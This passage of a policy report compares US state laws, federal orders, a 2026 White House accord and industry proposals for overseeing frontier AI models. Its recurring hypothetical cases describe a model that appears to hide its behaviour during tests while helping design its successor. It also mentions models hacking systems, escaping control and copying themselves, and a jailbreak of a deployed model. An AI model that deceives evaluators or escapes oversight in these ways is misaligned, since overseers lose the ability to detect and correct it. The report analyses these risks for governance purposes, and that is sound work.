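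Employees may give better warning. California and Illinois forbid developers to silence or punish safety staff who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern through it. In California, an employee who sues need only show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. These protections cover only people whose job includes managing the risk of serious incidents. Engineers on other teams, and all employees in New York, would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

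### The case for disclosure

The findings at the start of SB 53 explain why California chose disclosure. The major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, but the legislature found that not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. It also wanted the state to learn of new dangers early enough to respond.

One argument for disclosure is that it produces evidence for later, stricter rules. Officials who have read several years of plans, risk summaries and incident reports should know which tests the companies trust and what tends to go wrong, which would help with the measurement problem. California's Department of Technology must review each year whether the law's definitions still cover the right models and companies.

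Disclosure also makes a company's promises enforceable. A large developer in California must now write, publish and follow a safety plan, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. The company may change the plan, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These rules improve on voluntary commitments because they should make it harder for a company to abandon a safety promise unnoticed.

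### How a weak plan can comply

The laws list ten topics that a plan must cover but set no minimum standard for any of them. Suppose one company promises to withdraw any model that helps novices make a known pathogen in more than 5 of 100 trials, while another promises that its senior leaders will consider the test results and take whatever measures they think appropriate. If both companies find that their models helped novices succeed in 8 of 100 trials, and both keep using them, only the first has broken the law.

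This gives company lawyers a reason to remove numbers from safety plans. But vague plans may embarrass a company in front of customers and recruits, and companies that signed the EU's Code must define tiers of risk anyway. New York requires more detail and lets its new AI office, within the Department of Financial Services, demand further information, though the office has no express power to decide how much risk is too much.

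Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement as the first for large frontier developers. The auditor sees unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and must receive the same fee whatever the findings. An audit could therefore expose a company that does much less than it promises. But the auditor checks compliance with the law and the company's own plan, not whether the model is safe, so a company with a vague plan could pass.

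The fines are also small. A company with $500 million of annual revenue takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine for a single violation, in less than 18 hours. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be 1,500 times California's. The fine alone is a weak deterrent, although several violations could add up and a lawsuit brings bad publicity.

California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 contains none of these requirements,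 and only the audit requirement has reappeared, in Illinois.

### Case A under state law

Suppose again that the company in case A is a large Californian developer. SB 53 clearly applies, even though the company never releases its model. The company must assess the risk of using the model to design its successor, send the state a summary of that assessment, and follow its own safety plan. If the plan requires a pause when a model appears to hide its behaviour, continuing would be illegal.

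But the evidence is ambiguous, and the company, which wrote the plan, could reasonably conclude that a model acting more cautiously during tests has not "demonstrated" a materially higher risk. It would then have no incident to report, and the company's next summary might be almost three months away. New York's law might not apply, because it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in that state.

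A worried member of the safety team could go to the attorney general, which is probably the state's best chance of learning about the problem in time. But SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only a fine. This is frustrating because California's courts, unlike the EU's, have the company's offices and staff within reach. They could enforce an order to stop using the model if the legislature clearly authorized an official to seek one.

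### Case B under state law

Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, and none of the three laws limits its duties to American developers. California law formally requires the foreign developer in case B to publish a report. If the developer's revenue is below $500 million, the report can be little more than a list of languages, intended uses and restrictions, and there is no fine for failing to publish it. A larger developer would need a safety plan, but if it ignored a fine, California would have no assets to seize.

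New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement contains mainly names, addresses, owners and contact details, so the requirement is not really a licence. The penalty for not filing is 1,000 dollars a day. Neither law gives officials a way to recover a model's files once they are published, and people who remove a model's safeguards would probably not count as developers under these laws either.

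Even a Californian company could lawfully publish an equally dangerous model if its own plan allowed it. The laws would require the company to disclose its risk assessment, which might persuade others to object. But the company is allowed to disclose the assessment when it releases the model, so the weights could already be public by then.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws by passing a statute. A president cannot do this by order, and a federal agency can do it only within the powers Congress has given it. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

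In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that by November Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to block such laws.

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The order did not itself strike down any law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to do so.

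Not all states were deterred. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI increasingly often, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following month. But after the Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which mainly concerned discrimination by automated systems, the state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. In late November, Broadband Breakfast reported that it was still unclear whether a court would accept that theory.

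### What Congress may do next

A federal law is a more serious threat to the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. In July they and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would require safety plans, independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers.

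The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also stop states from placing new substantive duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. Supporters want one national standard, a reasonable aim for a technology that companies sell everywhere. A federal agency could also use classified intelligence that a state emergency office doesn't have.

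The argument that state laws create a patchwork is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice. A federal ceiling would stop states from tightening these rules as AI advances. Congress acts slowly, and as of mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

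After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive, although a federal standard may follow. On 19 November, Trahan proposed making the FRONTIER Act's requirements a minimum instead of a maximum, so that the Act would override weaker state laws but not stronger ones. A state could then still shorten a reporting deadline or require a tougher audit.

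Trump can veto such a bill, and Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the administration prefers light regulation. Democrats can probably block a bill that weakens the state laws, but they can't replace those laws with something stronger without Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers. So the state laws will probably stay in place for a while, unless the parties strike a deal or the courts intervene.

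### How the state laws score

| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mostly met for large developers | The laws expressly cover internal use, but smaller companies have few duties and lawful federal activity falls outside |
| Timing | Partly met | Plans and risk summaries come before any harm, but most reportable incidents come after it |
| Measurement | Mostly unmet | Companies choose their own tests and limits, and Illinois's auditors will check compliance, not safety |
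| Power to stop | Unmet | The laws provide for fines, but give no official a clear power to halt training, use or release |
| Reach | Mostly unmet | The states can reach developers with American offices, but cannot collect fines from those without US assets or recall published weights |
| Durability | Uncertain | Three states now have similar laws, but a single act of Congress could override them all |

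## US federal policy: executive orders and voluntary agreements

The federal government has no statute on frontier models to enforce, so it relies on executive orders and promises from the companies. An executive order can direct federal agencies and use powers granted by older laws, but it cannot by itself create a new duty for private firms. Much of federal policy on frontier AI is therefore voluntary, and a new president can reverse it in a day.

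### The reporting rule that Trump repealed

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden, with no penalties for breaking them. They promised to guard unreleased model weights against theft, share information about dangers, and test models before release, partly with outside experts.

Biden added a binding rule that October with Executive Order 14110, which the policy archive AGORA lists as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Developers had to notify the Commerce Department when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and how it performed when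 testers tried to make it misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, because a small specialised model might still help someone design a pathogen.

The rule applied to training, so the government would have known about a model like the one in case A before the company finished it, though the rule did not let officials block anything. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. By then, the Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting requirements but had not finalized them.

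### Early access under the June 2026 order

Trump addressed frontier models again on 2 June 2026, shortly before Amodei published his essay, by signing an executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Earlier drafts had asked developers for 90 days of early access to their models. The final order asked for 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

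According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to set up classified tests that identify "covered frontier models", and the NSA has the final say on which models qualify. A developer may ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive the model. These partners could include operators of critical infrastructure, who would then have time to repair their systems before attackers gained the same capabilities.

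This approach has two advantages over a FLOP threshold. It can catch a dangerous model trained with little computing power, and developers will find it harder to train a model to pass tests they cannot see. But the tests measure only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or that hid its behaviour from its developers, would not count as a covered model unless it also had strong cyber capabilities.

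Thirty days before release is also late for the government to first see a model. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, so under the order its staff could have used the model for about five months before the government saw it.

The order expressly rules out using this process to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* still calls the order the most far-reaching federal venture into the AI market to date, partly because Biden's order never encouraged developers to hand over the models themselves. The new order does go further on access to models, but Biden's order made reporting mandatory, whereas developers can now decline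 to take part.

The government and the major companies agreed on the details at a White House meeting on 4 August, and the government then kept them private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials have good reason to hide test questions that could help an attacker, but hiding the rules on who must be told what, and when, is harder to justify because outsiders can't check whether a company kept to the arrangement.

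### What federal testers can do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does much of the government's AI testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The NSA's process may build on this work.

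CAISI gives the government expertise that doesn't depend on companies' accounts of their own models. Its testers can also examine open-weight models without anyone's permission. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

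But CAISI cannot demand access to an unreleased model or stop a company from using one that does badly in tests. Loss of control is also not one of its main focuses, although its testers could learn to look for it. A future administration could close the centre, because no statute protects it. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) has the same name as a 2024 bill that would have established the centre's predecessor in law.

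### How the government took Fable 5 off the market

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed one on one company, Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, would be subject to export controls. Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer them, according to All Things How (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

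Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the national security concern in any detail. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, late that same evening according to Fortune (2026). Its other models stayed available.

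Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company called the problem narrow and had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm describes the directive as the first known use of export controls in this way.

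The Commerce Department's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Export rules can apply inside the country because showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The clause in Trump's order did not prevent this because it limited only the new review process, not older statutes.

Anthropic could have argued that a customer who types questions into Claude never receives the model, and that the department's past guidance did not treat remote use of software as an export. But a lawsuit would have been difficult, because the 2018 act exempts these decisions from most of the usual court review of agency action, and the government had not published the order when the legal forum Just Security analysed it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

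In November, not long after the intervention, Anthropic released the models' successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

The episode shows that Washington can act fast. Within hours of a letter, one of the world's most capable models was unavailable in every country. The EU's AI Office has not yet achieved as much. But the shutdown was worldwide only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. A company with reliable identity checks could have kept serving American citizens. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and they would do little about a model that was trying to escape, since American staff could legally keep running it.

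Anthropic said in a statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

### The Accord, clause by clause

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Company leaders' essays on limiting the pace of AI appeared the same month. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", under an order described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined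 the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

The text fills one page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of protection that companies should put in place:

- Internal controls. The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that its models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
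- An internal team. Staff check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator. Someone independent assesses whether the controls are working.
- A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. In another clause, they accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them either way.

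Large companies already oversee their accounts in much this way, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a board audit committee. This works fairly well in finance because the law requires it. Auditors apply detailed public standards, a federal body inspects their work, and investors can read their opinion. Under the Accord, the auditor's reports go to the board.

The first clause goes further than the June order because it mentions alignment, which is central to loss of control, and applies during training. The reference to hacking is clearly a response to the summer's escapes. However, the four layers set no level of risk at which a company must pause, and a board could decide that better monitoring would be enough to fix almost any problem.

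### The task force and its deadlines

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The task force adopted its charter in the middle of the month (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's 120-day clock, if counted from the charter's adoption, runs out in mid-February 2027.

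The Accord itself contained no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some:

| Deadline | What each company should have |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal team that monitors model safety, and an outside auditor |
| January 2027 | Dates for the board reviews |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls |

The details come from *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post).

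The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor can do useful work in that month, such as learning how a company's test environments are built. But the companies being audited will help write the standards, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has little reason to ask for strict ones.

### What happens if a company breaks its promise

The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the Accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The December deadlines carry no penalties either. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the government would need leverage from outside the agreement to make companies comply.

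| Source of leverage | What the government could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract law | Sue over a broken promise | The Accord names no remedy, and the government gave nothing definite in exchange |
| Procurement | Write audits into contracts for federal purchases, and cancel them after a breach | A company can give up the sales |
| Consumer and investor protection | Punish false public statements about safety | A company that openly abandons a promise has not lied about it |
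| Export controls | Cut off foreign users and staff within hours | American staff can continue |
| Emergency powers | Demand information, or block dealings with foreigners | Power over a purely domestic project is doubtful |

Consumer-protection law has made companies' promises enforceable before. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually cannot fine a company the first time it deceives the public, but it can obtain an order and seek large penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay 5 billion dollars for violating the order, about 9 per cent of the previous year's revenue and three times the share that the EU's AI Act allows as a fine. An AI company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could also face an order, and then a penalty if it violated that order. But seven years passed between Facebook's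 order and its penalty, which would be far too long if a model were escaping control.

Procurement is the simplest way to make the Accord partly enforceable. If the government bought AI services only from companies that met the January standards, a company that falsely certified compliance could lose its contracts and have to pay up to three times the government's losses. This would give companies that want federal customers a reason to comply, but it still wouldn't let an official stop a training run.

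An administration can also use unrelated powers to threaten a company that breaks its promises. After the Fable 5 directive, every signatory knows how much damage a letter from the Commerce Department can do. This threat probably makes the Accord more effective than its text alone would, but it also makes the Accord less predictable, because the government can punish a company that has kept its promises and overlook one that hasn't.

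### What Congress might add

Bills in Congress would impose requirements ranging from reporting to mandatory tests. The FRONTIER Act would turn some of the Accord's promises into law, including the outside audits, but it would not require developers to get permission to train or release a model.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least 1 million dollars a day. For a company with revenue of 50 billion dollars, a year of the minimum fine would be about 0.7 per cent of revenue, so the ban on deployment matters much more than the fine. The bill does not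 itself set a score that a model must achieve in the tests.

Some senators, including Bernie Sanders and Elissa Slotkin, have called for a pause. In December 2025 Sanders proposed a national moratorium on new data centres. This would slow the growth of computing power and be easy to verify, since data centres are hard to hide, but companies could still train more dangerous models in the centres they already have.

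The Democratic majorities that take over in January will make hearings and new bills more likely. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so even a popular Democratic bill would normally need Republican support to reach Trump. In its legislative framework (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026), the administration asks Congress to override state laws and create no new regulatory bodies. A bill to set up a licensing agency would therefore probably need enough votes to overcome a veto.

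### The case for the federal approach, and against it

The administration's best argument for voluntary agreements is speed. The six companies agreed to appoint outside auditors within about three months of signing the Accord, while Illinois's audit requirement does not begin until 2028. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce the duties on frontier models until August 2026. Voluntary standards are also easier to correct. If the January standards test for the wrong things, the companies and the task force can rewrite them at their next meeting, whereas a legislature might take years.

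The administration also argues that regulation would hold back innovation. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House said the June order was not model oversight, because "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". At the signing of the Accord, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Outside the government, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves questions unanswered.

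Competition with China is the strongest argument against strict rules. If such rules slowed American companies and Chinese companies overtook them, American officials could not inspect the developers of the most dangerous models. However, the argument depends on American companies using their lead to make their systems safe. If they use it to build the next model sooner, the risk of extinction may not fall, because a model that escapes control is equally dangerous whichever country built it. The usual way to end such a race is an agreement between the competitors, but The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that Trump had rejected that idea.

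Critics mostly object that the companies are judging themselves. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the Accord lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump has praised the industry's capacity for "tremendous self-policing", as quoted in *Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord* (2026).

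The critics have the stronger argument about extinction risk. Self-policing can work against dangers that would also hurt the company, such as a hack that embarrasses it in front of customers. It is weakest when caution is expensive and most of the possible loss would fall on other people.

### Case A under federal policy

If the company in case A has signed the Accord, its internal team should notice that the model may be hiding its behaviour, because the controls cover alignment during training. The outside auditor and the board committee should also hear of it. This is better than leaving the decision to the engineers and their managers, since independent directors may be less attached to the project.

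But the directors also know that a competitor is a few months behind. They could respond to the ambiguous evidence with more tests while staff keep designing the successor, which would arguably satisfy the Accord. The task force has asked for reports of rogue behaviour, but the company could decide that acting more cautiously during a test doesn't qualify.

The June order would add very little. Its 30-day window before release wouldn't apply if the company never released the model, and the NSA tests for hacking skill, not deception. If the Commerce Department learned of the model, it could send a letter like the one Anthropic received. That would shut every foreign researcher out of the project, which could slow it a good deal, but American staff could still finish the successor.

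### Case B under federal policy

The developer in case B has signed no agreements and sells nothing to the US government. The government's best chance to intervene comes before training, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips and the Commerce Department can refuse to license their export. A chip shortage makes a large model slower and more expensive to train, but a developer may smuggle chips, rent them in another country or find a method that needs fewer.

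US export controls generally do not cover software that anyone can download, so they would do little once the developer had published the model's weights. CAISI could test the model within days and warn hospitals, banks and laboratories about what it can do. The warning would help defenders prepare for a cyberattack, but it would be much less useful against a pathogen or a model that had started to copy itself.

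An American company could cause the same problem. None of the Accord's four layers covers publishing model weights, so a signatory could release an equally dangerous model to everyone if its board approved.

### How the federal approach scores

| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Partly met | The Accord covers training, but only for six companies that volunteered, and the June order covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities |
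| Timing | Partly met | Controls should operate during training, though the government may see a model only in the last weeks before release |
| Measurement | Partly met | Federal testers have expertise and classified information, but focus on misuse more than loss of control, and auditors have no agreed standards yet |
| Power to stop | Uncertain | Export controls took Fable 5 off the market in hours, but no law clearly lets officials halt dangerous training or use by Americans |
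| Reach | Mostly unmet | Chip controls can slow foreign developers, but the Accord does not bind them and nobody can recall published weights |
| Durability | Unmet | A president can revoke an order in a day, and a company can abandon the Accord without a stated penalty |

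## Proposals for a regulator that can test and block models

No US law clearly lets an official block the release of a model because it is dangerous. Altman and Amodei both asked the Senate for such rules in 2023. In June and July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hassabis each published a plan for federal oversight of frontier models. Anthropic's and Hassabis's plans would let somebody block a release, but OpenAI's would not.

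### The licensing proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities" and withdraw the licence if a developer broke its safety standards (Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*). In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider licensing or registration for both developing and releasing such models. A development licence would have let an official refuse permission before training began, which none of the summer 2026 plans would allow.

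Six days after the hearing, Altman and two colleagues suggested an international authority for AI in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They modeled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. The AI authority would inspect the largest projects, require audits and restrict how widely developers could deploy a model. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find those projects. The proposal did not discuss a weakness of the IAEA, whose inspectors can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot stop a government themselves. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

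In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (July 2023), Amodei recommended testing models at regular checkpoints during training and again before release, with a legal ban on deploying any that failed. He thought such standards might slow AI down substantially, which "may be a necessary outcome". He also warned that the science of testing AI was at an early stage, far behind that of testing cars and aircraft.

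By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind about requiring approval before release. He told senators that such a requirement would be "disastrous" for America's position in the AI race, according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). He still thought some policy was good, but had become more afraid that it could go too far. At the same hearing a senator asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set standards for AI. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman testifies at US Senate hearing on AI competitiveness*).

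### Three plans in six weeks

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June. Anthropic (2026) followed on 10 June with its *Advanced AI Framework*, the legislative proposal that accompanied Amodei's essay. Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his plan as a personal manifesto, so it does not necessarily bind Google.

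| Question | Anthropic | Hassabis | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above 10^25 FLOP, if the developer has over $500 million a year in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research | Those that reach set scores on benchmarks | The "most capable", with no threshold given |
| Who tests? | The developer, then an independent evaluator | A new standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | CAISI, plus private auditors and assessors |
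| Who pays? | Left open; options include public money and a common industry fund | Mostly the industry | Congress pays for CAISI, and developers hire their own auditors |
| What counts as failing? | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Not passing the body's tests; no pass mark given | Nothing, because CAISI only recommends changes |
| Who can block a release? | A federal agency, perhaps only through a court | The plan requires a pass but names no enforcer | Nobody |
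| What appeal exists? | Fast court review | Not mentioned | None needed |
| Is internal use covered? | Yes, in public risk reports | Not mentioned | Yes, in periodic outside assessments |
| What happens to state laws? | They stay unless federal law is at least as strict | Not mentioned | Federal law replaces those on the same risks |

*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all three wanted a body that could restrict access to models judged too dangerous. This is wrong about OpenAI's plan, under which CAISI's job is "not to approve or block deployments". Altman separately proposed an international forum that would share the technology with countries and companies that follow its rules (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Such a forum could withhold a model from outsiders, but it would not stop the developer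 from releasing it at home.

### Which models the plans would cover

Anthropic's proposed computing threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's. Its spending test would also cover a developer that was funded entirely by investors and used its frontier model only in-house. Most of SB 53's duties would not apply to such a company because it would have no sales.

Hassabis would classify a model as "Frontier-class" if it reached set scores on benchmarks that the standards body updates regularly, regardless of the computing power used. This deals with the worry that dangerous models will soon need less computation. But somebody has to test a model to know whether the rules apply, and a model that hides its abilities during tests could score too low to qualify. Also, if the body raises the required scores as the frontier advances, a model that can help someone make a pathogen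 may no longer be covered, merely because newer models are better.

His plan could apply to foreign and open-weight models too, so in principle it covers the developer in case B, who publishes model weights from abroad. But the penalty for failing is exclusion from the US market, which may not deter a developer who gives the model away.

### What happens when a model does badly

Under Anthropic's plan, a developer tests its models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It publishes the results when it releases a significantly more capable model, and an overall risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator sees the unredacted report, examines the developer's most capable models and publishes a review. The evaluator must say whether it disagrees with the developer's main claims,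 including the developer's estimate of each risk.

A federal agency then reads these documents. It could act on any of four grounds:

- the developer has not completed or published the required documents
- the evaluator was not qualified or not independent
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

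The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use. The fourth ground matters most for extinction risk, but it sets no numerical threshold, so evaluators might disagree about whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe is significant.

Anthropic's proposal is weaker than the Amodei essay it accompanies. Amodei writes that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fall short, whereas Anthropic presents the blocking power as one of several "possible approaches" and says lawmakers could begin with something lighter. The proposal also does not require a developer to wait for the evaluator's verdict before each release. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which could be nearly six months old, so a dangerous new model might reach customers before anyone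 outside the company had assessed it.

Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release, the same window as in Trump's June order. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The tests would cover hacking and biological threats, and would look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory, and a company that disliked them could argue for years that they were not. He would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, an idea that company heads developed further in the autumn. He told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026.

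OpenAI would make testing compulsory but let the developer decide whether to release a model. CAISI would examine each of the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and could then release the model anyway. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line review for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, calls this deadline rule the crux of the plan. The rule would have the least force when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission when the deadline passes. OpenAI argues that without a deadline, a slow evaluator could hold back the gradual releases that developers learn from, and it prefers several sources of expertise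 to "a single institutional gatekeeper". That is a reasonable concern about ordinary products but a poor reason to release a model that the government's own testers think could escape control.

OpenAI's proposal would put some pressure on developers in other ways. It would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had skipped a recognised safety evaluation, and companies would remain liable for severe harms. Neither measure would stop a developer determined to go ahead.

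### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI's plan is the most specific about outside inspection of internal use. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine "highly capable internal deployments", the company's monitoring of them, and its progress towards recursive self-improvement, and would report to CAISI. In case A, where staff use an unreleased model to design its successor, these assessors might well notice the problem, but they could not make the company stop.

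Under Anthropic's proposal, risk reports would cover internal models only if they were "substantially riskier" than those on sale. The company in case A could hardly deny that its model met this description. It is less clear whether the agency could then halt the work. The proposal refers to banning "deployment" and also uses that word for internal use, so the agency could argue that a ban covers internal use. The proposal doesn't mention halting training. Hassabis ties his tests to release and only encourages good practice inside the company, such as strong cybersecurity and vetting of key staff.

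### State laws under a federal regulator

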